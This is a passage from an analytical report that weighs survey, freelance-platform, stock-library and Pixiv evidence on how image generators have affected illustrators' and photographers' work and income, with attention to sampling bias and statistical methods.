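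| Illustrators among 787 Society of Authors members, 2024 | They had lost work because of AI | about 25% |
| Japanese creatives, survey reported in 2026 | They had lost income because of AI | about 12% |

These percentages differ partly because the surveys used different questions. An illustrator who loses a £500 job to Midjourney and replaces it with another £500 job has lost work but not income, so she would count towards the 46% in the British survey but not the 12% in the Japanese one. The Japanese survey also covered creatives in general, some of whom may do work that generators can't easily replace.

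### Who chooses to answer?

The Association of Illustrators recruited respondents through an open web link. Its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, begins by listing reduced fees, shorter deadlines, changing briefs and the imitation of artists' styles. The association says it will use the answers in campaigning and in talks with government, and asks readers to pass the link on to other illustrators, agents, teachers and graduates. It also tells illustrators that their experience counts even if AI hasn't affected them.

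Illustrators who have lost clients to image generators have more reason to answer this ten-minute survey than those with plenty of work, a bias researchers call self-selection. According to the invitation, more responses make the evidence stronger, but this is true only up to a point. With 549 responses, chance differences in who replied would usually move the 46% by about four points either way, and 5,000 responses would reduce that to between one and two points. But if illustrators who have lost work are more likely to reply, more responses of the same kind will reproduce the same error.

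Jiang and colleagues asked most of their respondents for evidence that they were professional artists, such as a portfolio, and sent each one a personal link, which kept out impostors. These checks didn't make the sample typical, because the first author, also a professional illustrator, asked artists in his own network to spread the first form through Bluesky, Discord and other sites. The researchers warn that people with strong negative views may have been more likely to take part because the survey was presented as being about AI's effects on the workplace.

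Nearly all of their respondents (99%) disliked generative AI, and 85% never used it in their work. By contrast, *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) reports that 58% of the 1,033 creatives surveyed by Envato, which sells stock images and templates, used AI every day. Each organisation mostly surveyed people it already had some connection with, and both results may be accurate for the people who replied. If anything, software companies' surveys are biased in the opposite direction from trade bodies' surveys. But even among Envato's respondents, only one in four reported any financial benefit from AI.

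### How far could the true figure be from the reported one?

The Association of Photographers, a British trade body with about 3,000 members, surveyed them in January 2026. Roughly 600 replied, and 58% of those said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Because the size of the membership is known, one can calculate how far the 58% could be from the true figure for all members.

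About 348 of the 600 had lost work. The other 2,400 members said nothing, so:

true share = (20% × 58%) + (80% × share among members who didn't reply)

If none of the members who didn't reply had lost work, the true share would be 348 out of 3,000, or about 12%. If all of them had, it would be 2,748 out of 3,000, or about 92%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range, which is 80 points wide because 80% of the members didn't reply. If those members were half as likely to have lost work as those who replied, the true share would be about 35%.

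The 3,000 members counted in the Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) include students, agencies and university courses, so some of those who didn't report losing work may not be photographers. The share reporting lost work may therefore be somewhat higher among working photographers than among all members.

The association's figures over time also suggest that the sample matters. Doran, the association's chief executive, reports that 30% of members surveyed in September 2024 had lost work. The figure was 58% in February 2025 and still 58% a year later. It seems unlikely that the share of members who had lost work nearly doubled in five months and then didn't rise for a year. Different people probably answered each time, or the association asked a slightly different question.

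The same calculation isn't possible for illustrators, because nobody knows how many people saw the link. But one can work out how the results would change if illustrators who had lost work were more or less likely to answer than the others. In 2026, 46 of every 100 replies came from people who had lost work. If they were twice as likely to answer, halving the 46 would correct for this, and the true share would be 23 out of 77 (23 plus the other 54), or 30%.

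| Illustrators who had lost work were... | True share in 2025 | True share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| half as likely to answer as the others | 48% | 63% |
| equally likely to answer | 32% | 46% |
| twice as likely to answer | 19% | 30% |
| three times as likely to answer | 14% | 22% |

The share varies widely from row to row, but it rises between 2025 and 2026 in every one. So if the bias was about the same in both years, more illustrators were losing work. For the true share to have stayed at 32%, illustrators who had lost work would have to have become about 1.8 times as likely to answer, relative to the others, as they were in 2025. That could have happened if, for instance, the campaign drew in angrier people or the mix of respondents changed. But it would take a large shift, so I trust the rise more than either percentage.

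A rise in this figure also doesn't necessarily mean that losses are speeding up. If a survey asks whether illustrators have ever lost work to AI, those who said yes in 2025 would say yes again in 2026, so the total grows as long as others lose work to AI for the first time.

### Large sums from few people

The photographers' survey found an average loss of £34,900 per person. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* notes that this was 142% more than the previous year's £14,400. The Association of Photographers' press release wrongly described this as income being "down by 142%", which is impossible because takings can't fall by more than 100%.

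The average loss of £34,900 appears to rest on only about 29 answers. PetaPixel gives the total loss as £1,012 million, but its conversion to $1.4 million shows that it means about £1 million, and £1,012,000 divided by £34,900 is 29. About 348 respondents had lost work, so fewer than one in ten of them seem to have given a sum. People with large, memorable losses may well be more likely to give one. With 29 answers, a single photographer who lost a £300,000 advertising campaign would raise the average by about £10,000.

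Campaigners have multiplied these averages by the total number of members. Doran's article multiplies £14,400 by 3,000 members to get a total loss of £43.2 million. PhotoWorkout's blog post *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* does the same with the 2026 average and gets £104.7 million, about a hundred times the total that photographers reported. Both calculations count the average loss for every member, even though 42% of respondents hadn't lost any work.

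Press reports say that the number of commissioned images that members licensed fell by 65% in a year. This matches the fall in the totals that PhotoWorkout gives, from about 1.8 million images to 628,000. But Videomaker gives the average per person as 10,500 in 2025 and 4,800 in 2026, a fall of 54%. Dividing the totals by these averages suggests that about 170 people answered this question in 2025 and 130 in 2026, so part of the 65% fall would be due to fewer photographers answering. The 54% fall per person is still large, if the two groups were similar.

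### Losing work while earning more

The photographers who reported these losses also said their income was up 10% on the year before. Within a few sentences of citing the 58% figure, Doran told the Communications and Digital Committee that average turnover in the previous survey was about £105,000, up 21% in two years.

Both can be true for several reasons. A question about lost work covers the jobs that went to AI but not any new jobs. A photographer who loses a £5,000 catalogue job to an image generator and wins an £8,000 wedding is £3,000 better off, but she would still truthfully report losing work. The average may also have risen because a few photographers did very well. Or the members who had the worst year may have let their membership lapse, so the survey reached only those still doing fine.

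Turnover also doesn't show whether photographers are better off, because it includes money they pass on to assistants, studios and stylists. One of Doran's members lost a £100,000 production, of which only about £20,000 was for the photography. So an average loss in turnover can be several times what the photographer would have kept, and average turnover can rise while profit falls.

Surveys of illustrators conflict in the same way. The Hireillo survey found rising median earnings for full-time illustrators in the UK and US, while the Association of Illustrators was finding more and more people who had lost work. The title of downthetubes' *Hireillo's new State of Illustration 2025 report points to decline* refers to a decline in the number of illustrators, so part of the rise in median earnings may come from low earners taking other jobs.

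Some illustrators have left in this way. Creative Boom interviewed Tim Easley, who took a full-time design job because so little illustration work was coming in, and Tom Parsons, who became an art teacher. Former illustrators may not see the next trade survey, or may feel that it's no longer for them, so these surveys can also understate the damage. The table above therefore includes a row that assumes people who lost work are less likely to answer.

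### Did AI cause the losses?

Illustrators often don't know why a job disappeared. Sometimes a client says that the marketing team has used Midjourney, but more often the client doesn't write. One illustrator told Creative Boom that his Instagram messages used to bring steady enquiries about album covers and beer labels, but had been "a ghost town" over the past year. Potential clients might be using image generators, or they might be short of money, or Instagram might be showing his work to fewer of them.

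Another illustrator, in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, said that budgets had been cut, agencies had lost contracts, publications had closed, and digital magazines had moved to quick social media posts that didn't suit her style. She would have lost work from any of these changes even without image generators.

Illustrators may overreport losses by blaming AI for an ordinary slow year, or underreport them because they don't know about enquiries they never received. Some surveys also group people who know they have lost work with people who only believe they have, which is weaker evidence. In the UK comics survey, for example, 36% "believe or know" that they have lost work or income to generative AI, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *Cartooning International*.

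Reports of falling income are also hard to interpret because freelance income varies a lot from year to year. If illustrators' earnings varied with no trend, about half of them would earn less than the year before. So the finding that more than half of UK illustrators earned less in 2026 would not be surprising even in a stable market. It is more worrying that 22% lost more than half their income, but one would need answers to the same question from before 2022 to know how unusual that is.

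### What the surveys are still good for

About 250 British illustrators say a client picked AI over them. Some may be mistaken, but it's unlikely that most are, so image generators are clearly replacing some commissions. The surveys can't show what fraction of all illustrators this has happened to, or how much the trade has lost in total.

The surveys are better at describing how the work is changing, because illustrators know their own deadlines and briefs. An illustrator knows, for example, whether a client has sent her a generated picture to redraw. The answers on deadlines also agree quite well across surveys that recruited people differently. In the UK, 27% of illustrators had clients who asked for faster work, while 33% of the artists in the study by Jiang and colleagues reported shorter turnaround times and 65% reported no change. This agreement is a little reassuring even if both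 groups were unusually critical of AI, although a shared bias could make both figures too high.

About a third of Jiang and colleagues' respondents had clients or bosses who encouraged them to use AI, about a third had ones who discouraged it, and the rest had ones who did neither. Most of the artists whose clients discouraged it were freelancers or dealt directly with clients, and those clients worried about copyright, quality and reputation. Artists under pressure to use AI tended to be company employees. One illustrator said that publishers firmly enforced their objections to AI while advertisers were laxer. Another, who also makes prints by traditional methods, said that AI pictures had brought more customers because people had discovered how much they cared about handmade things.

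A survey by Queen Mary University of London found that freelancers and other workers without standard contracts faced the highest risks from generative AI. A company can order its staff to use an image generator and keep paying them, but a client who starts using one can stop hiring the freelancer.

A better survey would follow the same illustrators every year, ask for the income on their tax returns, and mention AI only at the end. Some who gave up illustration would still stop responding, but the researchers would know who they were and what they had earned. Freelance websites already have part of this record, because they log each job and its price without relying on illustrators to explain why they lost work.

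## What happened to design and illustration jobs on freelance platforms?

After image generators arrived in 2022, designers and artists on freelance websites lost work relative to freelancers in other trades. One large study estimated the loss at about 2% of jobs, and another at 17% of job adverts. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers calculated these figures.

Freelance sites such as Upwork and Fiverr are a good place to look for early effects of image generators. An employed designer also does things like answering emails and attending meetings, so her employer can't cut a fifth of her job when Midjourney takes over a fifth of her work. A client on Upwork can buy a single logo, and if he generates the next one himself, he doesn't post a job. *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings article by economists who ran one of the studies, adds that these sites publish detailed records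 of freelancers' contracts and earnings, and that many freelancers finish several projects a month.

### Jobs and earnings on Upwork

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the public work histories of about 81,000 Upwork freelancers. It compares those who sold design, image editing or art with those in fields where an image generator is little help, such as data entry and administration. The comparison group excludes writers because ChatGPT affected them. The "after" period begins in April 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2. Midjourney followed in July.

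Designers and artists on the site got an estimated 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less there than they would have without the generators, according to a difference-in-differences analysis. The average freelancer in the sample made about $230 a month on the site, so a 5.2% drop is roughly $12. Writers' jobs and earnings fell by almost exactly the same percentages after ChatGPT came out.

These figures can't be read as ordinary percentages. Only 24% of freelancers started a job in an average month, so about three-quarters of the monthly records are zeros. Hui and colleagues transformed the numbers with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which works like a logarithm but accepts zero. A small change in a logarithm is close to a percentage change, but this approximation is inaccurate when most of the numbers are 0 or 1. One of their results doesn't have this problem. The chance that a designer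 or artist got any new job in a month fell by 1.4 percentage points, a drop of about 6% from the 24% average.

The earnings figure also depends on the unit of money. Counting income in cents instead of dollars would have produced a fall of roughly 12% from the same records, because the formula would have treated going from some income to none as a bigger drop. So the direction of the estimate is more trustworthy than its size.

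Hui and colleagues also repeated the analysis in other ways:

| Version of the comparison | Monthly jobs | Monthly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −2.1% | −5.2% |
| No adjustment for each freelancer's ratings and past work | −3.2% | −2.2% (could be chance) |
| Only freelancers with similar records before the release | −1.9% | −4.8% |
| The same designers and artists a year earlier | −4.3% | −17.0% |

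Every row shows a fall in jobs, but the fall in earnings is less certain, because without the adjustments it is too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate in the last row is probably too high, because it compares designers with themselves a year earlier and so includes the effects of everything else that changed between the two years, such as any drop in demand for online work after the pandemic.

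Some features of the study would lead its main estimate to understate the true effect. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, who ran the other study, date public access to Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 to July, August and September 2022. Few clients could therefore have replaced an artist with these tools in the first three months that Hui and colleagues count as "after". They also collected profiles only once, in April 2023, so anyone who had closed an account by then is missing. The losses were still growing when the data ended, six to eight months after the release.

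### Fewer adverts for graphic design

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, counted clients' adverts instead of freelancers' jobs, using about 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed freelance site. An algorithm grouped the posts by the skills that clients often requested together. After image generators came out, posts for image work (graphic design and 3D modelling) fell 17% relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work.

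An earlier draft, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), reports a fall of 18% for graphic design and 16% for 3D modelling. ChatGPT came out partway through the "after" period, and some of the design posts also asked for web skills such as HTML, which ChatGPT can write. With the data cut off at ChatGPT's release, the fall was 13%. The researchers also tested a false release date, January 2022, and found no effect, so the change does seem to have happened in the second half of 2022.

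Job posts of every kind were declining on this site. In the average country, weekly graphic design posts fell by roughly 30% and posts for the comparison jobs by about 14%. The 18% is the fall in design posts relative to the comparison jobs. Designers looking for work would have faced the full 30% fall, but the study attributes only the relative fall to image generators.

The draft also lists each job type's share of all posts in the year before and the year after the generators came out, and these shares show a much smaller effect.

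| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 22.15% | 24.29% |
| 3D modelling | 5.45% | 5.95% |
| Data entry, audio and video together | 12.18% | 13.51% |
| Graphic design posts for each comparison post | 1.82 | 1.80 |

Graphic design's share of posts on the site rose because writing and coding posts fell faster. Relative to the three comparison jobs combined, design posts fell by only about 1%. The same calculation for writing, before and after ChatGPT, gives a fall of 28%, close to the study's estimate of 30%. Simple post counts therefore support the finding for writing but mostly don't support the one for images.

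One likely reason for the gap between 1% and 18% is that the main estimate gives each of 61 countries equal weight, so a small market counts as much as the United States. If design posts stayed steady in the biggest markets but fell sharply in the small ones, the average fall across countries would be large even though the total number of posts fell only slightly.

The other reason also involves weeks with no posts. The researchers analysed the logarithm of the number of posts per week, and zero has no logarithm. The usual fix is to add one to every count, which makes falls in rare kinds of work look smaller than they are. Suppose design posts in some country drop from 40 a week to 20 and audio posts from 2 to 1. After adding one, design goes from 41 to 21, a fall of 49%, and audio from 3 to 2, a fall of 33%. Design then appears to have lost 23% relative to audio, although both halved. Audio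 posts were that rare in the average country.

Because of this problem, Demirci and colleagues also tried a statistical model built for counts, which allows zeros. It gave a fall of about 12% for graphic design, while other methods gave 16% or 17%. For 3D modelling, one method gave a fall of only 3%, which could easily be chance. A relative fall in design posts of around a tenth seems a reasonable estimate, but the true figure could be quite a bit higher or lower.

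That is also closer to Hui and colleagues' result than the headline falls of 2% and 17% suggest. A 6% fall in the number of people finding work seems compatible with a fall of perhaps 10% in adverts, especially as the two teams may have studied different sites.

### More bidders for each job

When clients post fewer jobs, the remaining freelancers compete for what is left. Demirci and colleagues measured this competition for writing and coding jobs after ChatGPT's release, but not for image work after the release of image generators. Among clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release, bids per post rose 8.6% more than for the comparison jobs, the maximum budget rose 5.7% more, and the number of skills requested rose by about 2%.

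The average budget can rise without clients paying more for the same work, if they give the quick jobs to ChatGPT and post only the hard ones. Posts for writing and coding fell 21%, so even with budgets 5.7% higher, the total budget on offer was about 16% lower. If posts for image work fell 17%, budgets would have to rise 20% to make up for it.

In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted over 3 million posts from 2021 to 2023 into 116 groups of skills. For work that ChatGPT could replace, mostly writing and translation, posts fell 24% relative to unaffected work, applicants per post rose by about 22%, and budgets didn't change significantly. The losses were concentrated in jobs of three weeks or less. In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that demand for text work dropped at once but freelancers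 left only slowly, which raises competition in the meantime.

A similar squeeze on illustrators is plausible, since many of their commissions on these sites are also short, but none of these studies measured bids for image work.

Teutloff and colleagues classified graphic design, Photoshop work and illustration as "unaffected" by ChatGPT, which couldn't make pictures when it came out. Job posts for unaffected work rose 17% after November 2022, but that figure is an average over 45 groups of skills, most of them not design, so it doesn't show that image generators had no effect on artists. Midjourney had also been public for four months by then, so any early damage to artists would fall in the study's "before" period. When the researchers removed the graphic design groups as a check, their results for writing barely changed.

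### Illustration posts in 2026

Most of the posts that Demirci and colleagues grouped under graphic design had little to do with illustration. The ten most frequent skills in the group begin with graphic design, Photoshop and logo design. Illustration comes tenth, after HTML, PHP and WordPress, which are for building websites. (The list also includes "Illustrator", but that is a drawing program from Adobe.)

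Studies that pool design and illustration jobs mostly measure design, because clients post far more design jobs. On Upwork, graphic, editorial and presentation design made up 10.47% of all job posts in the first half of 2026, while art and illustration made up 1.10%, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork. If clients stopped posting half of the illustration jobs, the combined total would fall by only about 5%.

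Art and illustration's share fell from 1.24% to 1.10% in a year, a drop of 11%. Graphic design also lost 0.14 percentage points, but from a base of 10.61%, so its share shrank by just over 1%. Video and animation grew from 8.60% to 9.98%. Some clients may have moved their budgets from still pictures to moving ones, which could benefit illustrators who can animate.

These figures are shares of all job posts, so the number of illustration posts also depends on how much the whole site grew. The report doesn't give the total, but if clients posted 13% more jobs of all kinds in 2026 than in 2025, the number of illustration posts stayed the same.

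Chin and colleagues also classified about 37,000 ChatGPT conversations from January 2025 to June 2026 into the same categories. Art and illustration made up 5.9% of them, over five times its share of Upwork posts. Graphic design, such as brochures and slide decks, made up 2.3% of conversations and 10.5% of posts. But the sample includes personal use, and people who ask for pictures for fun probably wouldn't have paid an illustrator. The researchers warn that the comparison can't prove that ChatGPT is replacing freelancers.

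The same report is more encouraging about posts that involve AI, such as a request for AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics. Their fixed budgets were 52% higher than those of other posts in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41% more hours. So clients were buying bigger projects at about the same hourly rate. These figures cover all of Upwork and may not hold for artists.

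Upwork earns money when clients hire people through it, and OpenAI sells a tool that clients might use instead, so both benefit if readers conclude that AI and freelancers work well together. An earlier Upwork analysis of more than 130 kinds of work reached a similar conclusion, which Axios summed up in its headline, *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025).

### When faster work sets a lower price

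None of these studies shows how the price of the same picture changed. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025, 11 of them in design and media. Several said prices fell as the work got quicker.

One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI can make one in 15 minutes at most. Another, Sajjad Hossain (a pseudonym), said his circle of freelancers had an unwritten rule not to design a logo for less than $5. By 2025 people were designing them for $1 to $3. Hossain had given up graphic design for academic writing.

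He first blamed inexperienced freelancers who undercut the others, then template sites such as Canva along with AI. Templates and newcomers were pushing down logo prices before 2022, and their effect would be hard to separate from that of image generators even with good records.

Some clients also cite AI to bargain for lower prices. Israt Jahan, who sells marketing services, said that when she asks clients why they are offering less, they tell her, "I can do this with AI, too."

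Ten of the 11 design and media workers used AI tools themselves. Hasan calls their position an "adoption bind", in which each freelancer uses AI to keep up with the others, and once everyone works faster, prices are based on the shorter time. Hasan presents this as a hypothesis to test, and no participant said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices.

The interviews are weak evidence about how common this is. Only three of the 30 participants described price pressure directly. Hasan found participants through his own network, referrals and Facebook groups, and 25 of them were students. They sold some of the cheapest work on the market. Their accounts are more useful for explaining how fees can fall without jobs disappearing.

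### From job posts to artists' incomes

On the site that Demirci and colleagues studied, the median post had a maximum budget of $168, and clients awarded as few as a quarter of the jobs they advertised. Part of a fall in posts might therefore be adverts that would never have led to a contract. Each post attracted 26 bids on average, so roughly one bid in a hundred won the job. Illustrators who live on book covers at £800 to £1,000 are mostly in a different market, and a 17% fall in adverts with a median budget of $168 is weak evidence of what happened in theirs.

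Hui and colleagues' earnings figure is closer to a measure of income, but it covers only one website. Only 14% of the freelancers in their image sample were based in the United States, and $230 a month can't have been the main income of many people there. A designer who lost $12 a month on Upwork might have made it up with work for private clients, or lost ten times as much in private work.

Clients can also leave a site and keep hiring artists. Somebody who finds a good illustrator on Upwork may hire her directly next time, which would look like a lost job in the site's data. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research showing that freelancers rarely work on several platforms at once and that online and offline hiring don't replace each other much, though that research dates from 2017. Teutloff and colleagues add that a site may change its prices or marketing, which could reduce posts for some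 kinds of work more than others. But such changes could explain the fall in image work only if they reduced posts for design and art more than for data entry in the same months of 2022.

The more serious gap is that both studies of image work end by mid-2023, when image generators were much worse than they are now at hands, lettering and keeping a character's face the same between pictures. The 2026 figures show only how clients' job posts were divided between kinds of work. Chin and colleagues had access to Upwork's own records, but for illustration they published its share of posts, not the number of contracts or the amount clients paid.

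## What happens when generated pictures are sold and posted beside human ones?

On stock libraries and picture-sharing sites, human and generated pictures appear in the same search results, so researchers can observe how they compete. This is harder on freelance sites, where there is no record of generated pictures. In one large stock library, total sales rose after generated images arrived, but sales of images made without AI fell by about 30%. On Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga-style drawings, illustrators posted about 10% fewer pictures after a strong image generator came out. Each picture also got around 30% fewer bookmarks, though a bookmark, unlike a stock sale, may not earn the artist any money.

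### A stock library that admitted generated images

In December 2022 a stock library with nearly half a billion pictures and videos announced that it would accept generated images if sellers labelled them. It still banned generated images that feature real brands, over copyright concerns. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) compared searches that the new policy affected, such as "tennis ball", with searches for brand names, such as Starbucks and Chanel. They collected 3.3 million images by about 62,000 artists under 1,841 search terms, and counted new images, sellers and sales for each term every month.

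The library's pricing makes its sales figures an unusually good guide to artists' income from the site. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures, and the artist gets 33% of what the buyer paid for each one, or about $1 a picture on a plan that costs $30 for ten. Human and generated pictures cost the same, so an artist can't keep a buyer by charging less, and her income from the site depends almost entirely on how many pictures she sells.

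*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, Waikar's 2025 article for Stanford's business school, reported 88% more active sellers and 23% fewer sellers who don't use AI. It also reported 78% more new images and 39% more sales, but those two figures are too low because they treat changes in logarithms as percentages. In Goldberg and Lam's study, which the article describes, the logarithm of the number of new images rose by 0.786. That is an increase of 119%, the figure they give in the body of their paper. The same conversion gives a 48% rise in sales. Both figures cover newly published images, so sales per new image fell 33%.

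*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), the abstract of a talk on a revised version, gives newer estimates. The last two rows of this table come from dividing the rows above them.

| Change where the library allowed generated images | 2025 paper, as publicised | 2025 paper, converted | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active sellers | +88% | +89% | +47% |
| Sellers of images made without AI | −23% | −22% | −29% |
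| New images | +78% | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | not given | −20% | −15% |
| Sales | +39% | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | not given | −32% | −28% |
| Sales per new image | −22% | −33% | −23% |
| Sales per new image made without AI | not given | −15% | −15% |

The two versions give different estimates of how much the market grew, but in both, artists uploaded fewer images made without AI, and each of those images sold about 15% less often. This is good evidence that buyers substituted AI images for human-made ones. If artists had only lost interest in uploading, buyers would have had fewer human-made images to choose from, and each should have sold at least as often as before.

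Sales per image are only approximate. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not how many times, so a photograph that used to sell fifty times and now sells five would show no loss. They also assumed that each image sold in the month its artist uploaded it. When they instead spread sales over the months that images usually take to sell, the growth in total sales shrank to 13%, while the fall for images made without AI stayed at about a third. In the affected searches, the share of new images that sold fell 4.8 percentage points from about 24%, a drop of a fifth. The average search term gained about 53 new images a month but only 3.4 more sales.

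The effect on the average seller is even less clear. The 2025 figures imply that sales per active seller fell 22% (1.48 divided by 1.89), while the 2026 figures imply that they rose 24% (1.82 divided by 1.47). Most of the difference comes from the number of sellers, which is much lower in the revision. For sellers of images made without AI, the 2025 figures imply 12% fewer sales each, and the 2026 figures imply almost no change.

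Even a steady average would leave out the artists who stopped, though not everyone counted as a loss quit altogether. Goldberg and Lam counted the artists who uploaded an image made without AI under a given search term in a given month. A photographer who switched to Midjourney therefore counts as a loss, as does one who stopped photographing tennis balls but still sold pictures of dogs.

If each of a seller's pictures sells a third less often, the seller has to upload 50% more of them to earn the same. That is much easier with a generator than with a camera or a drawing tablet. By May 2025 Adobe Stock held about 313 million generated images and 342 million others, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). Sellers had uploaded almost as many generated images in three years as other images in twenty. Adobe reportedly responded by limiting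 how many pictures each seller could submit, which suggests it thought supply was growing too fast.

### What buyers gained

Buyers seem to have benefited from the change, judging by their purchases. They bought more pictures in total at the same prices, and they bought generated ones even though these were labeled as generated.

To measure quality, Goldberg and Lam trained a model on images from before the change to predict whether an image would sell, based on its appearance and tags. Given one image that sold and one that didn't, the model picks the one that sold about 72% of the time, better than guessing but far from reliable. New images scored about 1% higher after generated images arrived. In the 2026 version, the improvement is 10% overall and 2% for images made without AI, probably because the weaker human sellers left.

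The gains were largest for unusual subjects. New images rose 163% and sales 63% under search terms that had few images to begin with, compared with 85% and 35% under more crowded terms. A teacher who needs a picture of an obscure festival may have found nothing suitable before, and few photographers would travel to photograph it for $1 a sale.

The evidence that generated images give buyers a wider choice has weakened. The 2025 paper reported that these images filled gaps that earlier sellers had left in the visual range. Goldberg now reports that they cluster in a small part of the range, which may limit their value, while artists who don't use AI have moved into niches.

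Those artists' uploads also fell less under search terms about people, by about 17% compared with 23% under other terms. An artist who sells a picture of a recognisable person must supply that person's signed permission, which a photographer can get from a model but someone using a generator may struggle to provide. Goldberg told Waikar that the less competitive sellers were "being squeezed out", and said "I'm not sure" about whether that was bad.

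### More pictures for the same viewers

Pixiv has over 100 million registered users, who can look at pictures for free, so there are no sales to count. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (Wei and Tyson, 2023) covers 15.2 million works uploaded to the site from January 2022 to the start of January 2024. Uploads rose from about 130,000 a week in October 2022 to about 200,000 in May 2023, with no matching rise in views or comments.

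If total views had stayed level, the average picture would have lost a third of its views. Human pictures probably lost less, because viewers could hide generated pictures, whose share of views was about 8 percentage points below their share of uploads. But generated pictures' share of bookmarks kept up with their share of uploads and reached 32% in April 2023. Viewers use bookmarks to save pictures to a personal collection, so some people clearly wanted to keep generated pictures.

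The number of artists posting human-made work for the first time was about 4% lower in early 2023 than a year earlier. This change is small and was measured without a comparison group, so it could easily have other causes.

### What illustrators on Pixiv did

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted on Pixiv before October 2022. On 3 October, the American company Anlatan launched the NovelAI image generator, which turned typed descriptions into polished anime-style pictures for as little as $10 a month. By November, 22% of new illustration posts on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of comic posts were, partly because AI could not reliably draw a character the same way in every panel. Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as the comparison group.

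Fewer than 0.5% of the established illustrators made generators their main tool. About nine in ten generated posts came from illustrators who joined after the launch, and these newcomers averaged 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for the established illustrators. So the study mostly measures how illustrators who kept drawing responded to the many newcomers.

In the six months after the launch, the established illustrators' uploads fell 10.1% relative to comic artists'. At 1.6 pictures a month, that is about one picture fewer per illustrator over the six months. The most prolific illustrators cut back more than average.

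Wei and Tyson, by contrast, found that people with older accounts were as active as before. But they didn't compare illustrators with anyone else, and they grouped accounts by age, so some accounts move into the older groups every month. The groups' total output can therefore hold steady while each illustrator posts a little less.

### If comic artists were affected too

Kim and colleagues compare illustrators' uploads with comic artists', so their 10.1% estimate is right only if NovelAI did not affect comic artists' uploads. If NovelAI had made comic artists upload 5% less, illustrators' uploads would have fallen by 14.6% (0.899 × 0.95 = 0.854). If comic artists had instead uploaded 5% more, perhaps because viewers tired of generated illustrations turned to comics, illustrators' uploads would have fallen by only 5.6%.

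About 4% of comic posts were generated, so some harm to comic artists seems likely. If the harm was proportional to the share of generated posts, comic artists cut their uploads by about 2% and illustrators by about 12%, which would make the published estimate slightly too small.

The results for artists who sell their work suggest an error in the other direction. Kim and colleagues classed artists as commercial if at least half their posts linked to a site where they could earn money, such as the subscription site Patreon or the comics shop Melonbooks. Uploads fell 14.3% among commercial illustrators and 9.4% among others, so the harm looks greater for people with money at stake.

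But the 14.3% comes from comparing commercial illustrators with commercial comic artists, whose uploads rose about 12% relative to those of other comic artists. Commercial illustrators' uploads held up about 6% better than those of other illustrators. Commercial comic artists may have posted more for reasons unrelated to AI. In August 2022, Comic Market, a huge Tokyo fair for self-published books, held its first summer event since the start of the pandemic, and artists post sample pages to advertise what they are selling. So the study doesn't clearly show that illustrators who earn money on Pixiv cut back on uploads more than hobbyists did.

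### Fewer bookmarks for each picture

Pixiv records when a viewer bookmarks a picture, so Kim and colleagues could count each post's new bookmarks by month. After the launch, human-drawn illustrations got 28.5% to 32.4% fewer new bookmarks than comics, depending on how the researchers adjusted for the age of the post.

The fall in bookmarks is larger than crowding alone would explain. If viewers had made as many bookmarks as before and spread them evenly over all illustrations, human pictures would have lost about 22% of theirs, because 22% of new posts were generated. Either viewers preferred to bookmark generated pictures, or comics were gaining bookmarks at the time for some other reason. The second explanation has some support, because bookmarks for illustrations and comics had already diverged in the two months before NovelAI came out. Kim and colleagues think that Comic Market was responsible,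 but Midjourney and Stable Diffusion also reached the public that summer and may have caused some of the early gap. The fall is probably real, but its size is less certain than the two percentages suggest.

### Competition or fear of training?

Illustrators may post less because they are losing viewers to generated pictures, which could mean fewer clients later. They may instead be posting less because they fear that AI companies will train on their work, in which case they would not necessarily lose clients.

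The best evidence for competition comes from fan art. Most pictures on Pixiv show characters from existing comics, cartoons and games. Kim and colleagues measured how heavily people had copied each of 56 franchises with generators by dividing the monthly number of generated pictures after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations before it. The ratio was highest for the video game *Genshin Impact* and close to zero for some others.

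Human pictures lost more bookmarks in franchises with more generated pictures relative to earlier illustrations. Compared with a franchise that had 10 generated pictures for every 100 earlier illustrations, one with 50 had a further fall of about 38% in bookmarks. Illustrators' fear of AI training alone would not explain this pattern in viewers' bookmarks. Uploads also fell more in these franchises, but that link was weaker and could be due to chance.

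Some illustrators adapted. The 15% who had relied most on descriptive tags that generator users also favoured reduced the share of such tags by about 2 percentage points from around 20%, while the other illustrators used them slightly more. The 15% whose usual franchises were most heavily copied added, on average, one extra franchise in every 17 months of posting. Kim and colleagues interpret this as spreading the risk. Part of the change may have happened anyway, since an illustrator who drew almost only *Genshin* characters one year is likely to draw something else eventually.

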